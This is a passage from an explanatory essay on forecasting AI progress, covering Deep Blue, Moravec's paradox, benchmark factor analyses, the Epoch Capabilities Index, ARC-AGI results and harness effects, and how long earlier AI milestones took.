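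So the team did much of the learning. Bar-Hillel had noticed the same thing about the MIT program thirty years earlier. Papert had said that Greenblatt "tamed" the computer, but according to Forbes, Bar-Hillel thought the computer had tamed Greenblatt, who learned from his program's failures how to write better programs.

### Why the method was so little use elsewhere

Suppose that in 1998 someone wanted to use Deep Blue's method to make a computer recognise cats in photographs. The method needs a list of legal moves, an agreed way for the game to end, and a scoring formula that people can write down. A photograph is a grid of brightness values with no moves and no opponent. Anyone who had a formula for scoring how likely a grid was to contain a cat would already have solved the problem and wouldn't need Deep Blue's search.

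For translation, a computer can produce thousands of candidate English sentences and search them for the best one. But to score a candidate, it has to judge whether the English means the same as the original, and nobody could write that down the way Hsu's team wrote down the value of a pawn. John McCarthy gave another reason the method worked for chess. In a remark quoted on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he said that chess programs rely on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". There are far more ways to continue a sentence than to continue a chess game.

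Brooks (2017), a roboticist who used to run MIT's main computer science laboratory, points out that neither Deep Blue at chess nor AlphaGo at Go could adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

Part of the method was useful later. AlphaGo and AlphaZero also search through possible moves, but they get their scores from neural networks that have learned from large numbers of games. Search became useful for Go once researchers had found a way to replace the handwritten formula. This was a modest transfer, and someone watching the 1997 match would have had trouble predicting when researchers would find that replacement.

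Deep Blue's victory therefore provided almost no evidence about general intelligence (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). People tend to read more into such victories because, in other people, skill at one task usually does indicate related abilities. Brooks gives the example of someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether anyone can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer those questions.

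The names researchers give their work encourage the same mistake. Mitchell revives a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who called the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies the complaint to tests with names like "reading comprehension", on which a system can sometimes do well by using statistical shortcuts in the questions.

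Brooks's examples were true of the systems of 2017 but have since dated. Language models can now answer his Frisbee questions. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but programmers now use language models to write code at work.

### Moravec's paradox

If difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, a pattern the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 may be a better one. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox*.

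His explanation was evolutionary. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he says that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top, and it only works because it relies on this older, mostly unconscious knowledge. People see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is.

People judge a task by the effort it takes them, so calculus seems hard and riding a bicycle seems easy. That effort is different from how hard the task is to automate. Simon once said that everything interesting in thought takes longer than a tenth of a second, which he described as the time it takes you to recognise your mother. Recognising her is very hard to program by hand, but it became much easier once programs could learn from examples.

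If lack of awareness were the whole explanation, the paradox should have gone away at that point. Moravec also claimed that the old skills need more machinery, which would explain why robots' hands have lagged behind. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, written before GPT-5, noted that fine motor control was far behind language models and gave tying shoelaces as an example of an "easy" problem that remained. It expressed doubt that breakthroughs in robotics would easily follow those in generating text and images.

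The two claims also lead to different predictions about conversation. Talking takes most people little effort, so if effortless things are hard for machines, conversation should be among the hardest. Mitchell put it in that group in 2021, along with walking down a crowded pavement. But language is very recent in evolutionary terms, so on Moravec's explanation it should be easier to automate than walking. Language models now hold fluent conversations, while walking down a crowded pavement is still hard for robots. Evolutionary age was the better predictor here, and people can also estimate it before a problem is solved.

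Moravec's paradox doesn't neatly order tasks by how hard they are for machines. Mitchell counted translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines, but nobody would have described it that way in 1966. The paradox also draws attention to surprising cases, so tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, don't get mentioned.

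### When the current method looks like the limit

Past milestones can lead people to expect too much, as discussed so far, but they can also lead people to expect too little if they assume that future machines will work like the ones that reached those milestones. Ege Erdil (2025) collects several examples in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

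In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can "write a set of procedures or rules" for every contingency. That was a fair description of Deep Blue. But AlexNet had come out the year before, and over the next decade networks learned to do many things for which no one could have written the rules.

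Bar-Hillel had assumed something similar about conversation in the 1960s. He said we don't know what enables people to converse intelligently, and that if we did, we could perhaps build a computer to do it. Engineers have since built computers that converse, even though we still don't know how people do it.

Once learning from examples had taken over, some economists began to call AI systems "prediction machines". They expected AI to make statistical predictions cheap, so that businesses would use many more of them. The description suited the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned to predict a label from labelled data. Erdil says that generative AI overturned this view. That's a little unfair, since a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. But knowing that AI systems made predictions gave people little idea of what those systems would be able to do. In 2018, hardly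 anyone who heard "prediction" would have thought of a machine that debugs software.

Erdil's best example is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in Harvard Business Review in 2016. The table had no entry for question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. These omissions weren't errors, because Ng was describing AI as it was then. But a reader who expected AI only to improve at the tasks in the table would have missed all five.

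Ng also offered a rule of thumb that if a person can do a mental task with less than one second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Mitchell thinks this was too optimistic because it ignores how much goes on unconsciously in that second. But anyone who treated one second as the limit would have underestimated AI at programming, which takes people hours. Business Insider, by contrast, expected too much of AI at driving when it predicted in 2016 that there would be ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

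Erdil thinks an influential economic forecast repeats the mistake. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. His calculation is roughly that language models could affect 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be worth the cost for 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent. Costs on these tasks would fall by 15 percent, so the same spending would produce about 17.6 percent more. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for "LLMs, but better", but he objects to the 20 percent, which counts only tasks that language models already seem suited to.

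He doesn't reject extrapolation altogether. He thinks it is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, he would start from what the human brain needs in order to do them:

- The brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of thirty, so growing up takes around 10²⁴ operations.
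- A person learns from a lifetime's worth of data.
- The learning method itself has to fit in the genome, so it takes up less than 100 megabytes.

Erdil says that developers can now match the brain's computing speed, the total computation it does in a lifetime and, for most tasks, the data it learns from, but that they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found such a method, and physical limits imply that it used fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. He estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI so far, and expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the fifteen factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, so if the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance of finding the method by 2030 is 20 percent. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be well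 above 10 percent, since developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The weak point is the assumption of "equally likely". The biology doesn't require it, and researchers don't search the way evolution does. Starting from 10²⁶ instead of 10³⁰ lowers the 20 percent to about 16, but a different guess about the spread could change it far more. Still, the calculation doesn't depend on which tasks machines have mastered so far.

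Erdil also uses Moravec's paradox to guess what comes next. Machines should first catch up with humans on tasks where they have plenty of data and the human brain has no especially efficient method. Scientific reasoning fits this description better than seeing or moving. A 2023 study of which jobs language models would affect treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job was safe, but Erdil thinks that in the long run it is a sign that the job is at risk.

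### Have language models supplied the missing piece?

A month after that essay, Erdil debated Patel, who was more optimistic than he was, in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. Patel also interviewed Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded Mechanize with Erdil, a company that aims to automate work. Erdil expected a machine that could do literally everything a remote worker does in around 2045. This is consistent with the essay, since someone can give human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and still expect it much later. In both the essay and the interview, he argued that what AI can do today is a poor guide to what it will do next.

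Dwarkesh Patel asked why we shouldn't think that with language models "we got the big missing piece right", and that developers are now just adding to it. He pointed out that the additions seem to take little extra work. By his estimate, turning a model trained on internet text into ChatGPT took about one percent more computing power, and teaching models to reason step by step also took a small fraction of the total. Perhaps getting them to use a computer for long tasks would take just as little computing power.

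Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same about AlphaZero five years earlier, calling it a "mini AGI" that only needed some text and some context. Adding those wouldn't have worked, he said. He also thought that reasoning seemed to take few resources only because of everything people had built first. In 2015 it would have meant training on tens of thousands of chips and collecting trillions of words of text. Erdil added that AlphaZero had impressed people by learning games from scratch, but the approach didn't work very well when people tried it on mathematics.

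The mathematics example supports him less than it seems to. In July 2024, nine months before the interview, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, AlphaProof, combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model. People translated the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in that language that a computer could check. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language, and models have since gone on to much harder mathematics.

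Erdil was right that AlphaZero's method didn't produce a mathematician by itself. It needed a language model to suggest proof steps and a proof checker to provide the feedback that winning and losing provide in a game. But the method was still useful, much as Deep Blue's kind of search became useful once machines could learn to evaluate positions. If language models are like AlphaZero in this way, they may be a large part of a more general system and still need another part that nobody has found.

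A language model can do some tasks that its developers never specifically trained it for, a kind of transfer that AlphaZero never showed. Patel gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which could play the video game Pokémon Red to some extent without special training. Erdil answered that Claude could probably give a person decent advice on getting out of Mount Moon, one of the game's caves, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when playing the game itself.

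Erdil was also not much impressed by how quickly models had learned to reason. Many of the big milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, had involved complex reasoning of some kind, so he thought people could have expected it to come relatively early. He considered that success little evidence about whether a model can pursue a goal for weeks in an unfamiliar setting. Patel objected that a program that wins at the strategy game StarCraft already pursues a goal over a fairly long time. Erdil replied that it does so only inside one narrow environment.

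Besiroglu said he would change his mind if he saw a model finish an arbitrary video game that was released after the model's training ended and had no tutorials online.

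## How well one test result predicts another in current AI systems

When Besiroglu asked for a model that could finish a new video game without tutorials, he wanted evidence of *transfer*, the extent to which success on one task brings success on another. Developers and outside testers now run the same language model on dozens of benchmarks, so anyone can check whether models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at programming, in which case one score helps predict the other.

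### From a table of scores to one factor

The usual analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the models' scores differ.) A table with twelve benchmarks then has a total variance of 12.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component. If scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together, it captures nearly all the differences between models. Its variance divided by the total variance is the *share of variance explained*.

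In the simplest case every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. With K benchmarks,

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair of twelve benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component explains 8 percent of the variance in scores when r is 0, 54 percent when r is 0.5 and 100 percent when r is 1. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. The average correlation between them was 0.79, which would give 81 percent by the same calculation, and the first component explained 79.4 percent.

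*Factor analysis* is closely related to this method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that psychologists developed it to separate the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each test. They treat the shared variance as a sign of an underlying ability, or *factor*. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often run the same calculation on random numbers and discard any factor no larger than chance would produce. One factor in Zhu's table passed this check.

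A share of 79 percent means that a single number for each model is enough to reconstruct most of the differences in the table, not that a model has 79 percent of general intelligence. A task on which every model scores zero has no variance, so it can't affect the result. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying tasks that machines can't do yet.

### How much one factor explains

One dominant factor also appears in several other recent analyses, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

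| Analysis | Data | Share explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, models with at least eight scores | About half |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset of model responses called WILD | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
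| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. With only five benchmarks, the largest component explains at least 20 percent of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer's five all test knowledge, mathematics or programming in text, whereas Epoch's collection also includes video questions, operating a computer and building factories in a game. This wider range probably explains some of Epoch's lower figure. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

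Researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* kept up to three, while earlier studies that Zhu reviews found between one and eight. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few abilities.

Zhu also tested prediction directly. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, which sets models tasks from professional jobs. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and tried to predict models' scores on it from other information. The release date and scale of a model explained 46 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. The model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77 percent, and three factors computed from those eleven explained 81 percent. So an average of other tests is a good predictor, and a more detailed profile adds a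 little. (The small advantage of the three factors disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.)

This extends a 2024 result in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a few components of a score table to predict how language models would do on other tasks, including ones that take several steps. But both kinds of prediction need examples, and there are none for a task that no machine has done. Someone can estimate a new model's GDPval score before running the test because many other models have already taken it, and their results show how GDPval scores relate to scores on other tests.

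### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Tables of benchmark results have many gaps. Testers rarely run the newest models on old benchmarks that have become too easy, and the oldest models would score zero on the newest benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. Its method for filling the gaps is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model.

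They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is and how difficult the benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

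For example, the estimated C is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of σ(−1.2), or 23 percent, and GPT-5 a score of σ(1.95), or 88 percent. On a much easier benchmark, both would score near 100 percent, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish them.

A computer starts with rough values for every capability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them. Only differences between models are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty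 of zero. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

The method predicts scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining on average 81 percent of the variance on those with more than 40 scores. But it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case", though they chose it for simplicity. The index also correlates strongly with the benchmarks that go into it, with a median of 0.90, but this is expected because it is calculated from them.

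A comparison with *time horizons* is more informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people need for the task. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability. On the remaining models, the line explained 85 percent of the variance. The median was 62 percent when they did the same with individual benchmarks.

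The index orders benchmarks by how hard they are for AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds human scores to the scale, points out that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. This is Moravec's paradox again, and it means a high index value doesn't guarantee success at tasks that look easy.

### Scores that rise together over time

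Epoch compared 17 benchmarks in *Benchmark correlations* and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 within a category. Epoch warns that the range of model release dates can inflate such correlations. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and a model from 2019 will rank near the bottom on almost any of them.

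The effect can be large. Suppose half the models in a table date from 2023 and half from 2026. On each of two tests the older models average 40 points and the newer ones 60, and within each year the scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 points. Suppose also that among models of the same year the two scores are unrelated. The yearly averages lie 10 points on either side of the overall average, so across the whole table

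correlation = 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8

A person choosing between two models from 2026 would learn nothing about one score from the other, despite the correlation of 0.8.

Zhu tested how much of the common factor reflects models' release dates by removing the part of each score that the date predicts, then repeating the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 percent to 59.6 percent. The sample was small, and the data were compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each base model only once instead of including several reasoning settings, the fall was 24 points. The first factor remained the largest, so the date doesn't explain all of it. The adjustment may also remove too much, since newer models really are better.

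Krakauer instead looked at models from one period at a time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released since September 2024, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. He takes this as a sign of growing specialisation. But the later group contains only four models, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Some of the tests had also become so easy that the best models barely differed on them. His result is suggestive but too weak to base forecasts on.

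The time trend misleads anyone trying to work out whether being good at mathematics makes a model good at programming. It is still useful evidence about whether next year's models will be better at both, as long as whatever made both scores rise continues.

### One ability or many investments?

The Epoch post that found one component explaining half the variance also found a second, only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers for long tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5.

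This small component matters because it bears on why the large one exists. Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better scores everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either world, so a large common factor has a likelihood ratio near 1 (see the first section) and should hardly change anyone's mind about which world we are in.

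Claude's profile is a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become as exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that the lead in software had lasted for most generations of Claude, but the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics, or general improvement may have narrowed the gap.

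The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. Progress on today's benchmarks would help with those tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world it would help very little until someone collected the right training data. Epoch suggests testing this by finding an unusual benchmark that models weren't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models were trained on.

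### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The ARC benchmarks are the best-known attempt at such a test. They began with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Chollet wrote that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill at a particular task, and the score won't show how well the system handles other tasks. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

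Chollet argued that the intelligence in the Deep Blue project belonged to the researchers, and that people mistook Deep Blue for the process that made it. He concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new skills.

His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorising them shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used more complex puzzles. The best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24 percent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated, largely because of software that developers had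 built around the models.

ARC-AGI-3, released that month, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the public to set that standard, and people could solve all the games.

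In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 it scored 0.37 percent, the best result that Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed. The high score on the first test did not predict a high score on the other, even though the same organisation runs both and both aim to measure how well a system learns new rules.

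Low launch scores on new versions of ARC Prize's test are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because ARC Prize designs each version to expose what current models can't do. If testers choose tasks because models fail at them, low scores are unsurprising and reveal little about how models would do on a new task picked at random.

The other complication is the *harness*, the software that shows the model each stage of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old messages instead of deleting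 them. The score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the result suggests that the early scores were low partly because the harness discarded information the model needed. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same measure, so 38 percent is closer to human performance than it sounds.

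Scores rose quickly even without that change. On the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, the record rose in July from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent on a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

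The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7. The Next Web also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the OpenAI harness with its reasoning setting turned off, well above its score on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. On these games, the way the model kept track of earlier moves affected its score more than the amount of reasoning it did before the next move.

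Astra's most impressive result for transfer is how little practice it needed. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after machines could finish the games. By Chollet's definition, learning an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a person is much better evidence of intelligence than playing a familiar one well. But his definition also takes account of what a system has already learned, and a model trained on vast amounts of text and code brings far more experience to a new game than any person does.

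Astra's success is harder to interpret as evidence for the deep world. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for about six months, with 25 games that anyone could practise on and $2 million in prizes. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI trained its models on similar games. If it trained them heavily, some of the skill came from that practice, which Chollet would call buying skill. If it did little such training, the jump shows a lot of transfer. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

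A test outside ARC has probably come closer to meeting Besiroglu's condition. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But Besiroglu asked for an *arbitrary* game with no tutorials online, and this one is a sequel to a popular game that players have written a great deal about. A model could learn much of the strategy from the original.

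### From tests to work

All these comparisons are between one test and another. Zhu notes that even the benchmarks that imitate paid work do not show how well a model would do the work itself. Most jobs lack the clear question, the fixed amount of information and the automatic marking that a test usually has.

Sometimes a test doesn't measure its own task well. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic checks test whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

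Faulty checks make models look less capable than they are, while problems seen in training make them look more capable. A programmer who solved all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified correctly could still fail the checks on 82 or more, so a model with a very high score may be recalling some solutions from training. These faults may help explain why Ho and colleagues predicted time horizons less accurately from SWE-bench Verified scores than by guessing the average for every model.

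Success is much less clearly defined in research than in software repair. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task by themselves) the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

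Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to satisfy. Still, programming benchmarks would miss this pattern, because they would have given the agents credit for code that ran, whereas the researchers cared whether the research was good.

Many uses of AI also depend on a person acting on its advice. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether language models that do well on biology tests help beginners in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 people to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. The core series was completed by 5.2 percent of those with language models and 6.6 percent of those without.

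That is four people against five, so the trial doesn't show that the models were either harmful or useless. With so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size would more often than not miss even a doubling of the success rate. When the team pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Strong scores on biology questions had given people reason to expect a large effect, but the trial didn't find one, perhaps partly because a beginner can read good instructions and still handle the equipment badly. The models dated from mid-2025, and current ones may help more.

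Software has fewer physical obstacles, and far more people already use AI to produce it. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of the output of programmers who used AI. Coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the highest figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release.

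Some of that extra code may have made the releases better, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Some may also have gone into projects that nobody finished. Either way, someone who correctly predicted how much AI would speed up coding would have greatly overestimated the number of new programs, and overestimated the number that people wanted to download by even more.

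## How long earlier problems took to solve

The argument from past delay rests on the claim that earlier problems took decades to solve, and most of the famous ones did. Machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any person at chess, and about 38 years at draughts. But they took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at sorting photographs into categories.

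These figures come from AI Impacts (2020), a group that researches the future of AI. For each task, it looked for when machines first performed like a human beginner and when they first matched or beat highly skilled people. Some people had expected machines to go from the first level to the second quickly, because beginners and champions have nearly the same brains. The table adds poker, speech recognition, translation and protein structure from other sources.

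| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human rating | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: beginner level | 1994: a program holds the world champion to draws | 38 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier: better than a beginner | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beginner level | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 |
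| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | 1997: better than average | 2015: a program that nobody can expect to beat | 18 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: level of an untrained person | 2015: level of a trained person | 3 |
| Speech recognition | 1952: digits spoken by one person | 2016: claimed parity with professional transcribers on phone calls | 64 |
| Translation | 1954: a demonstration with 250 words | 2018: claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese news | 64 |
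| Protein structure | About 1970 or earlier: a known open problem | 2020: near experimental accuracy in most cases | About 50 or more |

### Chess in thirty years or fifty-seven

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years between a program playing at beginner level and one passing the best human rating. The count starts in 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein played at about 800. That rating comes from a chart in a book by Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The count ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had reached by then.

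Deep Blue's 1997 win doesn't count as the end point here because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Even Rybka led by only 51 rating points, which means it should score about 57 percent against the weaker player. The comparison is rough because Rybka's rating came from a separate list for computers.

From 1957 to 2006 the best programs gained about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. From 2006 to July 2020 they gained another 656, or 47 a year. If these ratings are roughly right, programs improved at about the same rate above the human level as they had below it.

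Someone who starts or stops counting at another well-known event gets a different wait:

| Start | Years to 1997 (Deep Blue beats Kasparov) | Years to 2006 (Rybka's rating passes Kasparov's) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949: Shannon outlines how a program could play | 48 | 57 |
| 1957: Bernstein's program plays like a beginner | 40 | 49 |
| 1967: Greenblatt's program beats amateurs | 30 | 39 |

All six figures are fair answers to how long chess took, so a sceptic can cite 57 years and an optimist 30, both using correct dates.

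### Uncertain starts and generous finishes

The dates for the other games have similar problems. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts around 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television. It is unclear how well the program played, and the safer start of 1961 gives a wait of more than 33 years. The 1994 finish is a little generous, because the program Chinook took the world title without ever beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. They had drawn six games when Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer.

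*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so programs took somewhere between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range, which they had done by 2017.

StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, is the least clear-cut case. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from 1998, when the game came out. People who write StarCraft programs told Korzekwa that a program that could beat a novice had probably been possible from the beginning. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but they played StarCraft II, a sequel released in 2010. Counting from that release gives a wait of eight years instead of twenty.

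AlphaStar wasn't clearly superhuman either. In 2019 it reached the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That put it among the best 135 or so, but behind the very best. Many observers complained that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right.

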